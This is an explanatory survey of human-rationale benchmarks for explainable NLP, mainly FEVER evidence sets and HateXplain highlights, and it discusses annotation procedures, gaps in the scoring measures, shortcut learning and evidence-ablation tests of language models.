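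*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) applies the method to e-SNLI. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin, the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." The hypothesis follows from the premise and the explanation together, so the prover accepts the explanation without revision. It would also accept any other wording with the same logical content.

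Validity tests the argument but doesn't show how a classifier chose its label. An explanation can pass by just repeating the hypothesis, since any statement entails itself. Camburu and colleagues tried to remove such empty explanations from the dataset. A good explanation can also fail if it is translated badly into logic.

Neutral pairs are again difficult because the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, so there is no proof to check. Abzianidze proposes replacing written explanations with records of a systematic search for a counterexample, and says the method should cover neutral pairs. An existing program could produce the proofs automatically. People have already labelled more than a million sentence pairs, and Abzianidze thinks getting proofs for at least 20,000 of them is realistic.

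## FEVER: evidence sentences for factual claims

In FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), annotators started from a single claim, such as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", and had to find Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted it. The group of sentences an annotator selected is the human rationale. One sentence that refutes the Kauai claim describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island and doesn't mention Fiji. In e-SNLI, workers were given both sentences and only had to explain how one related to the other.

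Fifty trained annotators produced *FEVER*'s 185,445 labelled claims in two stages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Half of the annotators worked only on the first stage, writing the claims.

### Writing and altering the claims

Each writer received a random sentence from the opening section of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims from it, each about a single fact. The writers also received a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. This let them write claims that weren't just rewordings of the source sentence, which would have been too easy to check, without relying on general knowledge that Wikipedia might not support. For example, one source sentence listed India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China mentioned its population, so a writer could claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

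The writers then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines use "Barack Obama toured the UK" as an example.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
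| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

An altered claim can still be true. If a claim about Obama visiting one country is changed to say he visited France, both versions could be true, so annotators did not judge the claims until the second stage. In trials, most writers found it hard to negate a claim without just adding "not". To discourage this, Thorne and colleagues made the form highlight any altered claim that contained the word.

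### When the evidence is enough

In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, so they had to look for evidence themselves. The form showed them the opening section of that page and of the pages it linked to, and they could add any other Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

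Under the guideline, annotators had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to accept the claim or stronger reason to reject it. If they were unsure, they had to work out what else to add. They could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the subject. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer is not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Without something more explicit, the right label is "not enough info".

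FEVER's evidence sentences are therefore enough to establish a verdict, but they may have little to do with how anyone reached it. An annotator who already knows that Los Angeles County is the most populous US county would still look up and select a sentence that says so. A model that selects the same sentence has found an adequate justification, but its verdict may have come from information it learned in training.

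Some of the recorded sentences are not enough by themselves. Many Wikipedia sentences refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and annotators could use the page title to identify the person. The form did not record when they did this, so a reader who sees only the sentence may be unable to connect it with the claim.

### Evidence sets and the FEVER score

One FEVER claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." According to a sentence on the page about the riots, they took place in Los Angeles County, and according to a sentence on the county's page, it is the most populous in the country. Verifying the claim requires both sentences, so they form one evidence set. Annotators had to combine several sentences for 16.82% of claims, and for 12.15% the sentences came from more than one page.

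A claim can have several evidence sets, any one of which is enough. In the guidelines' example, "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732", one set is a sentence that calls him a politician and soldier, and another is a pair of sentences about his army command and date of birth. As printed, the first set doesn't give his year of birth, so it supports only half of the claim. Since even the guidelines' example has this gap, annotators working at two or three minutes per claim must have left some too.

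The main measure for the dataset, the FEVER score, combines the verdict with the evidence. For one claim, let y be the correct label, ŷ the model's label and P the sentences it submits. The claim scores 1 if

ŷ = y, and either y is "not enough info" or E ⊆ P for at least one recorded evidence set E.

An answer scores 0 if its label is wrong or its evidence is incomplete, and the FEVER score is the average over all claims. A model that labels the Rodney King claim "supported" but submits only the sentence about the riots scores 0. If it submits both required sentences and three irrelevant ones, it scores 1.

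Thorne and colleagues' baseline system picked five pages and then five sentences that shared distinctive words with the claim, and a classifier chose the label. It labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but scored only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. For about 19% of claims, then, it chose the right label without finding a complete recorded evidence set. The three labels are equally common in the test set, so a program that always answered "not enough info" would score 33.33%, slightly more than the baseline's 31.87%.

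The researchers then ran a competition on a separate set of 19,998 claims, and 23 teams took part (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). The organisers also calculated precision and recall for the evidence. Recall is the share of claims for which the submitted sentences included at least one complete evidence set.

| System | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | FEVER score |
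|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP (1st) | 42.27 | 70.91 | 52.96 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group (2nd) | 22.16 | 82.84 | 34.97 | 62.52 |
| Athene (3rd) | 23.61 | 85.19 | 36.97 | 61.58 |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.18 | 50.02 | 64.85 | 57.36 |
| Baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 18.26 | 27.45 |

Papelo had by far the highest precision and the best F1, but came fourth because the FEVER score does not penalise extra evidence sentences. If a claim has one recorded sentence and a system always submits five, the system's precision on that claim can't exceed 20%, but the system can still get full credit. A reader who wanted a short justification would probably prefer Papelo's evidence to Athene's. The FEVER score is a poor measure of how concise an explanation is, so evidence F1 should appear beside it.

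### Claims without any evidence

"Not enough info" claims make up about a quarter of the training data and a third of the test data. Annotators recorded no evidence for them, because no sentence shows that Wikipedia lacks the information. The dataset therefore has no reference for scoring explanations of these claims, and a model that labels them correctly receives full credit whatever it cites.

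Classifiers still need text to learn from when a claim has no evidence, and the choice of text affects what they learn. Thorne and colleagues tried using either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. When they supplied the correct evidence, the classifier trained with random sentences was more accurate, at 88.00% against 80.82%. In the full system, where the search often returned related but uninformative sentences, the same classifier scored lower, at 23.53% against 32.57%. It had learned to recognise unrelated text, so it treated related sentences as evidence even when they were uninformative.

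Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found a more extreme case in a dataset of scientific claims. They trained a classifier with a fixed placeholder as the evidence for every "not enough info" claim. It recognised every placeholder in the test data but mislabelled all 54 examples in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient. A high score on this label may therefore be a poor measure of whether a model can recognise insufficient evidence.

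### How much the annotators missed

To check the labels, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 randomly chosen claims. Fleiss' kappa was 0.6841, close to the 0.7 reported for SNLI, where annotators didn't have to find the evidence first. This figure measures agreement only on the labels, and people can agree that a claim is true while selecting different sentences to support it.

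For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against this fuller set, the regular annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%. Almost everything they selected was valid, but they missed more than a quarter of the valid evidence.

The researchers also checked 227 claims themselves and found 91.2% correctly annotated, which leaves about 20 with errors. Only four had the wrong label. Most of the others had the right label, but the selected sentences weren't enough to justify it. This is compatible with the high precision in the expert comparison, since a sentence can be relevant to a claim without settling it. A FEVER annotator may therefore have recorded too little evidence to justify the verdict, or may have left out other sentences that would justify it equally well.

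Most of the low recall came from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor". An expert found 34 further evidence sentences for that claim, mostly from lists of his films, such as "In 2000, he starred in the Priyadarshan-directed comedy Hera Pheri". Suppose the regular annotator recorded only the first sentence of his page, and a model labels the claim "supported" and cites the sentence about *Hera Pheri*. The label is right and the sentence proves it, since anyone who stars in a film is an actor, but the FEVER score, evidence precision and evidence recall for the claim would all be 0.

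The instructions made such gaps more likely. When a main sentence needed support from others, annotators had to add as few as possible, and when several entries were equally relevant, "such as a list of movies", they had to select only the first. Submitting more sentences improves a system's chance of including the recorded one, so the missing evidence gives developers another reason to make their systems cite too much.

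Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the baseline's test predictions that were scored as errors. In 210 of them (22%), the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Some of these predictions may also have had the wrong label, so it isn't clear how many were fully correct. The researchers accepted that complete annotation was not feasible, but considered the recorded evidence good enough for automatic scoring during development. For a more reliable evaluation, they recommended that people check the rejected sentences.

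### Evidence added after the competition

The organisers of the 2018 competition followed this recommendation for part of the test set. On 18,846 of the 19,998 claims, at least one system had failed on the label or the evidence. Three of the organisers and volunteers from the teams judged the evidence that the systems had submitted for a sample of these claims.

When Thorne and colleagues published their report, they had covered 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences. They also found 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that could be settled using Wikipedia, of which 44 were true and 43 false. A system that gave the right answer to one of these, with good evidence, would have scored 0 for that claim. Only three claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" turned out to be mislabelled.

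These rates probably overstate the problem for the whole dataset, because the sampling favoured claims that many systems had failed. The 618 claims were also only about 3% of those that qualified, though annotation was still under way. The organisers intended the new evidence for the test set, so it would not help developers scoring models on the public development claims.

### Reaching the verdict from the claim alone

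Even if the evidence were complete, a model could label many FEVER claims correctly without reading it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to label the claims without any evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best system from the competition, which did use evidence, was only about eight points better.

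Much of this comes from the way writers altered the claims. Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by

p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)),

where w is a phrase and l a label. The first factor favours common phrases, and the second favours phrases that make the label more likely. For refuted claims, "did not" came first. Of the training claims that contained it, 83% were refuted, although refuted claims make up only a fifth of the training data. For "yet to" the share was 90%, and for "failed to" 88%. Highlighting "not" in the form had evidently not been enough, and writers who avoided the word had often used another stock phrase.

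BERT might also have learned some of the answers from its training text, which included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler classifier. It reached 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success came from patterns in the claims themselves.

They then built a test in which the wording of a claim doesn't help a classifier judge whether it is true. In one original pair, the claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the sentence confirms it. They wrote a second claim and a second sentence in which he is American. Each claim is true according to one sentence and false according to the other, so a classifier that sees only the claim will be right half the time.

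| Classifier (with evidence) | Original claims | New test |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, the competition's best system | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

All three classifiers received the evidence as input but still did little better than chance on the new pairs. The test is somewhat artificial because some of the new sentences contradict well-known facts, but it shows that a classifier can be highly accurate on FEVER while making weak use of the evidence.

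Evidence improves accuracy on the original data. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, was 61.50% accurate with the claim alone and 88.93% accurate with evidence. With the "not enough info" claims excluded, the figures were 79.09% and 92.24%, so a model could label most supported and refuted claims correctly without evidence.

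This limits what a FEVER score can show about an explanation. Suppose a system takes its labels from the claim-only BERT classifier, which we assume is right 61.7% of the time for each label. Suppose it also takes its evidence from Athene's search component, which found a complete evidence set for 85.19% of the claims that needed one. If the two parts succeed independently, the FEVER score is 0.617 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8519), or 55.6%. That score would have placed fifth in the 2018 competition, even though the evidence would have had no effect on the labels.

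A direct way to test whether a model uses the evidence is to keep the claim and change the evidence. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), one model given swapped evidence followed it about 46% of the time and kept the original label about 23% of the time. A score based only on the original claim-evidence pairs would not distinguish these two behaviors.

### Later datasets

Several later datasets change the kind of claim or evidence. FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to fool existing systems, and HoVer has about 26,000 claims that need evidence from several pages. SciFact uses research abstracts instead of Wikipedia. AVeriTeC uses real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), AVeriTeC presents evidence as questions and answers and has a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

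FEVEROUS adds tables and their cells to the possible evidence and treats "not enough info" differently from FEVER. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* that the FEVEROUS scoring software requires a recorded evidence group even for this label. A model therefore gets credit for saying that the information is insufficient only if it also identifies what the annotators considered relevant.

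*CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese version with 30,012 claims, comes closest to addressing the missing evidence. It followed FEVER's procedure but encouraged annotators to find as many evidence sentences as they could. Label agreement was higher than FEVER's, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7934. The researchers checked 700 claims and found 84.4% had both a correct label and correct evidence. But supported and refuted claims still average only about 1.5 evidence sentences. Without a comparison against expert annotators, like the one done for FEVER, it's hard to know how much evidence is missing.

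### Scoring language models' evidence

Current language models can read a whole document, give a verdict and cite the sentences that support it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, compared such citations with FEVER's recorded evidence, using only supported and refuted claims. They then deleted the sentences each model had cited and had it check the claim again. A model that depended on those sentences should answer "not enough info", unless other evidence remains.

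The last column below gives the accuracy after the first deletion as a share of the original accuracy.

| Model | Evidence F1 | Label accuracy | Accuracy kept after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72.21 | 87.24% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.89 | 80.78% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71.63 | 83.19% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.17 | 83.08% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FEVER in the usual way | 79.99 | 96.18% | 89% |
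| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained to abstain without evidence | 78.12 | 95.66% | 1% |

The last two rows matter most for the use of human rationales as a standard. Both models agree with the annotators about equally well, with the one trained in the usual way slightly ahead. But that model kept 89% of its accuracy without the sentences it had cited, while the other kept almost none. Evidence F1 alone does not show this difference.

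Missing annotations complicate the test, because a model that still calls Akshay Kumar an actor after one sentence is deleted may reasonably be relying on any of the other 34. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but when they repeated the deletion four times, Gemini kept less than 2% of its accuracy and the conventionally trained Llama kept 89%. Leftover evidence is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

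Deng and colleagues tried to repair the evidence, but only for training. Three language models independently picked supporting sentences for each claim, and the researchers added those that a majority had chosen. With this addition, the last model in the table found more of FEVER's recorded evidence, and its recall rose from 83.29% to 85.89%. But its precision fell from 77.90% to 71.64%, and its F1 fell from 80.50 to 78.12. The model may have cited too many sentences, or it may have learned to cite valid ones that the original annotators had missed, and lost points for them. People would have to read the extra sentences to find out which.

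The same repair raised evidence F1 on SciFact from 52.73 to 70.82, even though the model was trained only on FEVER. Training on the fuller evidence therefore seems to have improved the model in a way that FEVER's own evidence score did not reflect.

Chen and Li counted only the evidence that annotators had recorded. They asked how much of an improvement in a joint score comes from better verdicts and how much from better evidence. For FEVEROUS, they used two systems that search for evidence, DCUF and the newer UnifEE, and four trained classifiers that choose the verdict. They saved the verdicts and the evidence separately, then scored every combination.

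| Labels based on | Scored with DCUF's evidence | Scored with UnifEE's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF's evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE's evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Switching entirely to UnifEE raised the score by 9.61 points, but most of this gain required no change in the labels. When the classifiers chose their labels from DCUF's evidence and the researchers then attached UnifEE's evidence for scoring (the top right cell), the score rose by 7.92 points. A joint score depends on whether the label is correct and the evidence set is complete for the same claim, not on whether the classifier used that evidence to choose the label.

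A system can also reach the wrong verdict when it has all the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked the recorded evidence through a fact-checking system built on a model with 9 billion parameters. They used 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and at first let the system search only small collections of annotated evidence. It answered "not enough info" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. In 33 of these cases, the model had been given the complete recorded evidence.

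One of those claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system found the recorded evidence sentence, which says that the holiday does honour them, and the model correctly reasoned in writing that the claim was false. The model then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage for this and changed the verdict to "not enough info". The explanation would score perfectly against the human evidence, although the final answer was wrong and the model's stated verdict contradicted its reasoning.

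Pavlíček and colleagues didn't add missing evidence either. They warn that other sentences may be enough even when the recorded ones are absent, so a gap in the recorded evidence doesn't prove that a failed search caused the error.

All of these scores compare whole sentences. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) looks at smaller units in 186 samples. People marked the relevant text in each sample twice, once in the annotation program Label Studio and once in a custom-built interface. Every language model had a higher token F1 against the Label Studio annotations than against the other set. The two sets differed systematically, and the study suggests that the two settings led people to mark text in slightly different styles or amounts of detail.

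## HateXplain: highlighted words in hateful and offensive posts

HateXplain contains three people's verdicts on each social media post and, for hateful and offensive posts, the words they highlighted as the reason. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first hate speech dataset with highlighted words and phrases. People often disagree about whether a post is hateful, and they have nothing comparable to the Wikipedia sentences that FEVER annotators could look up when unsure about a claim.

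### Posts found with a word list

The dataset has 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Mathew and colleagues merged the word lists of three earlier studies and searched for posts containing any of the words. The tweets came from a random 1% of tweets published between January 2019 and June 2020. The researchers left out reposts and duplicates. They also left out posts with a link, picture or video, because annotators might not have been able to see what the post referred to.

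The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, 621 people classified 20 posts each, and the researchers kept the 253 who did it accurately. Three annotators then judged each post, choosing a class (hateful, offensive or normal) and naming any groups the post targeted, such as Muslims, women or refugees. The highlights, the third kind of annotation, came later.

A post's class is the one that at least two of its three annotators chose.

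| Network | Normal | Offensive | Hateful | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 5,770 | 2,328 | 708 | 249 |
| Gab | 2,044 | 3,152 | 5,227 | 670 |
| Both | 7,814 | 5,480 | 5,935 | 919 |

A post is undecided if its three annotators each chose a different class. Mathew and colleagues excluded the undecided posts from their analysis, which left 19,229 posts.

Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.46. Mathew and colleagues point out that this is much higher than in earlier hate speech datasets, though it is still low for labels treated as correct answers. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report a slightly lower alpha for the labels, 0.42, and an alpha of 0.49 for the highlights.

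### Highlighting after the vote

After a majority had labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words or phrases that could justify that label. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but they report in a footnote that this was not always possible.

A highlight in HateXplain justifies the class chosen by the majority, and the person who gave it may never have labelled the post. The paper's abstract describes the highlights as the parts of the post on which the annotators based their labelling decision, which is a stronger claim than the procedure supports. e-SNLI's workers similarly justified labels they may not have chosen.

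Annotators highlighted no words in the normal posts, which make up 41% of the 19,229. HateXplain can therefore be used to score explanations of why a post is hateful, but not of why a post is acceptable. If a classifier wrongly flags a normal post, there is no human rationale to compare its explanation with, even though the person who wrote the post is probably the most likely to ask for a reason.

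It is understandable to leave these posts unmarked, because a post is usually acceptable for lacking an attack, and people can't highlight missing words. The same problem arises with e-SNLI's neutral pairs. But some harmless posts contain words that show they are harmless. If someone repeats a slur while complaining that a stranger shouted it at them, the words about the stranger are a good reason to label the post "normal", but HateXplain doesn't record them.

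### Turning several highlights into one reference

Mathew and colleagues also wanted to train models on the highlights, so they needed to combine each post's highlights into one set of word weights that could be compared with a model's attention weights. Attention weights add up to 1, so the combined weights had to as well.

The calculation has two steps. Each person's highlight becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every marked word, and averaging these lists gives each word a value a between 0 and 1. A softmax function then turns the averages into weights:

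weight of word i = exp(aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the words in the post and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the marked words.

Suppose three people highlight words in a ten-word post. All three mark the first word, two mark the second, one marks the third, and nobody marks the other seven.

| Word | Average | Weight if τ = 1 | Weight if τ = 0.2 |
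|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Marked by two | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Marked by one | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

With a temperature of 1, the seven words that nobody marked together receive 54% of the weight. Mathew and colleagues introduced the temperature to avoid this, and tuned it on validation data. At 0.2, the unmarked words receive less than 4%, but the word that three people marked has more than five times the weight of the word that two people marked. The temperature therefore changes the size of the gaps between the weights but not the order of the words, which comes from the annotators.

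For a normal post, every word gets the same weight, so each word in a 20-word post gets 0.05. These equal weights give training a target, but they don't represent a reason for the label.

Token F1 and IOU F1 require a list of marked words instead of weights. Some researchers keep the words marked by at least half of the annotators who highlighted the post, and others keep every word that anyone marked, so scores from different papers may use different references.

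### What people marked

People marked an average of 5.47 words in hateful posts and 5.48 in offensive ones. The average post in the dataset has 23.42 words, so the marked words make up a little less than a quarter of it.

The three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts are a slur for Black people, a slur for Jewish people and an old-fashioned spelling of "Muslims". Mathew and colleagues found these words in 30% of all hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three are an insult based on intellectual disability, a sexist insult and the word "white", and they occur in 47% of the posts. Two of the six words, "white" and the old spelling of "Muslims", only name a group.

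The highlights give little information about what makes a post hateful rather than offensive, a distinction people find hard to make. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves offensive posts out of its main version of HateXplain because the two classes and their highlights are confounded.

In an example from Muscato and colleagues, a post calls people who support illegal immigration and Islamic refugees idiots. Two annotators chose "hateful" and one chose "offensive". One of the highlights for "hateful" has five words, and four of them also appear in the eight-word highlight for "offensive". Scoring one against the other would give a token F1 of 0.62, even though they support different labels. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot".

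### Scores for models trained only on labels

Mathew and colleagues trained three fairly small neural network classifiers and BERT on the labels alone, then compared the models' explanations with the highlights. The explanations came from LIME or, where the model had them, from attention weights.

| Classifier | Explanation from | Label accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
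| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 |
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.361 | 0.605 |
| BiRNN with attention | Attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| BiRNN with attention | LIME | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 |

BERT has the best token F1 and AUPRC in the table but the worst IOU F1. With attention weights, its IOU F1 is 0.130 while its AUPRC is 0.778. The paper doesn't explain this gap, but it probably comes from how the scores are calculated.

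AUPRC needs only a ranking of the words, but a researcher has to decide how many words to select before computing token F1 and IOU F1. Mathew and colleagues always took the top five, because five is about the average length of a highlight. Suppose a person highlights one phrase of five consecutive words, and BERT's attention ranks those words 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 9th out of 23. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7 + 5/9)/5, or 0.78. The top five contain three of the person's words, so token F1 is 0.6.

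Now suppose the three words that BERT found are the first, third and fifth words of the phrase. They form three one-word spans, each with an IOU of 1/5 with the person's phrase. None passes the threshold of 0.5, so IOU F1 is 0. If BERT had found the first three words instead, they would have formed one span with an IOU of 3/5, which counts as a match. People tend to mark phrases, while attention picks out scattered words, and IOU F1 heavily penalises this mismatch. BERT also splits rare words into pieces, so its top five tokens may cover only three or four words. This might be why it does worse than the smaller networks on this one measure.

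The AUPRC is well above chance. For a post of 23 words with five or six marked, a random order would score about 0.33 by Bestgen's method. So BERT's attention ranks the words much as people would, and the IOU F1 of 0.130 is mostly due to its top words being spread out.

Scores from another measure with almost the same name can be misleading here. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.38 and a token F1 of 0.60 for attention on HateXplain, but its IoU is the proportion of words that overlap, with no threshold. By the formula IOU = F1/(2 − F1), BERT's token F1 of 0.497 in the original paper would correspond to an overlap of roughly 0.33. Comparing 0.38 with 0.130 would therefore wrongly suggest that explanations had improved threefold.

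The scores also depend on which attention weights a researcher uses, since BERT has many sets of them in different layers. Mathew and colleagues used the last layer. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used one set from an earlier layer of a BERT model, also trained on labels alone, and reported an IOU F1 of 0.019 and a token F1 of 0.122. Only 26.5% of the words selected this way were in the human highlights, compared with about 23% expected from choosing words at random.

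Mathew and colleagues also tested faithfulness. Removing the five words that BERT's attention ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.447 on average, while keeping only those five words lowered it by 0.057. The prediction therefore depended mostly on those words. But matching the highlighted words didn't guarantee the right label. In one published example, a post calls the Holocaust a hoax and says that Hitler should have exterminated the Jews. BERT gave high weight to several of the words a person had highlighted, but classified the post as offensive instead of hateful.

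The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Most hateful posts came from Gab and most normal ones from Twitter, so labelling every Gab post "hateful" and every Twitter post "normal" would be right 57% of the time. The classifiers weren't given the source of each post, but they could have learned to recognise each site's style. I don't know whether they did. If so, a faithful explanation would mark stylistic quirks that no annotator would highlight, and it would get a low score even though it revealed a real fault in the classifier.

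### How well could a list of words do?

Because of how Mathew and colleagues found the posts, a word list that ignores the classifier and marks every slur and group name could score well as an explanation. Suppose annotators highlighted five words in a 23-word post, including one slur and one group name. If the list marks only those two words, precision is 1, recall is 2/5 and token F1 is 0.57, which is higher than any token F1 in the table above. If those two words were ranked first and the rest were in random order, the expected AUPRC would be 0.63, about as good as the smaller networks.

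This calculation uses an invented post. Mathew and colleagues did not score a word list, and its average over the real posts could be much lower, since many highlights contain no slur. Without this baseline, which would be easy to calculate, it's hard to tell how much of a score like 0.497 reflects anything more than recognising bad words.

A word list would be much worse at classifying posts than at explaining their labels. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) cites earlier work in which a list flagged texts and people judged only a small share of them to be hate speech. Some uses of a slur are friendly, and a word that is a slur in one culture can be harmless in another. HateXplain's normal posts came from the same word search as the rest, so a list would flag many of them. But the explanation scores cover only posts that a majority called hateful or offensive, so marking the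 same words in normal posts would not lower the list's score.

The search could not find hateful posts that contain no listed word, so a high score on HateXplain does not show how well a model would explain such posts. The dataset does include some hate that is not expressed through a slur. Eilertsen and colleagues show a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. The human highlight is "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". A list of slurs and group names would find only "refugees" and get a token F1 of 0.33. Even the full highlight leaves out the comparison between people and diseased animals that makes the post hateful, so a reader has to infer it from the five words.

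Mathew and colleagues tested how classifiers treat harmless mentions of a group. They compared normal posts that mention a group with hateful or offensive posts that don't, and measured how often a classifier gave the hateful or offensive post the higher toxicity rating. Random guessing would reach 0.5. The smaller networks trained on labels alone reached between 0.604 and 0.662, and BERT reached 0.709. These averages give extra weight to the groups with the worst results, but they show that the classifiers often rated a harmless mention of a group as more toxic than an attack on someone else.

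In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) tried to reduce bias by masking group names during training, in models that also learned from the highlights. Their abstract reports less bias, but in their tables the measure just described fell from 0.713 to 0.703, and from 0.705 to 0.655 with another setting. They suggest that when the name is hidden, "we must get rid of them" could be about mosquitoes or a people, so a model that learns to react to the phrase alone will also flag harmless posts.

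Annotators are right to highlight the group name, because the post isn't hateful without it. But a classifier that reacts to the name alone will also include it in its explanations and get partial credit. No experiment described here shows that highlight scores favour such classifiers, but the scores arguably can't be used to detect them, because the harmless posts on which they fail have no highlights. It can also be hard to tell from a marked word how a model labelled the post. A model that Eilertsen and colleagues trained on highlights put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, yet correctly labelled the post as normal.

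### Labels that two researchers disputed

In 2025, Eilertsen and colleagues checked whether the dataset's labels were at fault in the 597 of 1,922 test posts (31%) where their model disagreed with them. Two researchers with a background in hate speech reviewed these posts independently and judged 335 of them (56%) to have problematic labels. Some posts labelled normal insulted people for belonging to a group, some labelled hateful had no clear target, and the labels did not separate hateful from offensive posts consistently.

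If the reviewers were right, at least 17% of the test labels are questionable. They checked only posts where the label differed from their own model's prediction, so they would have missed any wrong labels among the other 1,325. But they may have been inclined to side with the model. And because the original annotators agreed so little, two new readers would be bound to disagree with many of the majority labels in any set of posts. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 335 cases may be legitimate disagreements.

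They report that accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% after they removed the 335 posts. A large rise was certain, because every post they removed counted as an error. With 597 errors in 1,922 posts, accuracy is 68.9%, and removing any 335 of the errors raises it to 83.5%. The new figure is therefore not evidence that the reviewers chose the right posts.

A wrong label also affects the highlights. If a majority labels a hateful post normal, the post has no reference highlights. If a majority labels a harmless post hateful, the two or three people who chose that label are asked to highlight words that justify it, and a model then scores lower if its explanation omits those words.

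### Newer datasets with highlighted hate speech

HateBRXplain has 7,000 Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese. According to *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), they come from posts by Brazilian politicians in the second half of 2019, and half are offensive. Experts rather than crowd workers annotated the comments, using only two labels. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 for the labels, and agreement on the highlights was also higher than in HateXplain. Fewer labels and better-trained annotators could both have contributed to the higher agreement.

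The scores are also higher. Eilertsen and colleagues list an IOU F1 of 0.586 and a token F1 of 0.670 for LIME applied to BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, compared with 0.118 and 0.468 for BERT with LIME on HateXplain. The difference could come from the texts, the annotators or the way different teams calculated the scores, so it doesn't show that the Portuguese model bases its predictions on better reasons. When Eilertsen and colleagues took explanations from the attention of a BERTimbau model trained only on labels, both scores were 0.

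*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) added highlights to 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English texts that already had labels. Three people highlighted each text. Their agreement was moderate at first, so the researchers gave them more guidance and had them repeat the work until agreement improved. This makes the reference more consistent, but it may also have trained the annotators to drop real differences of opinion. As in HateXplain, the texts without hate have no highlighted words.

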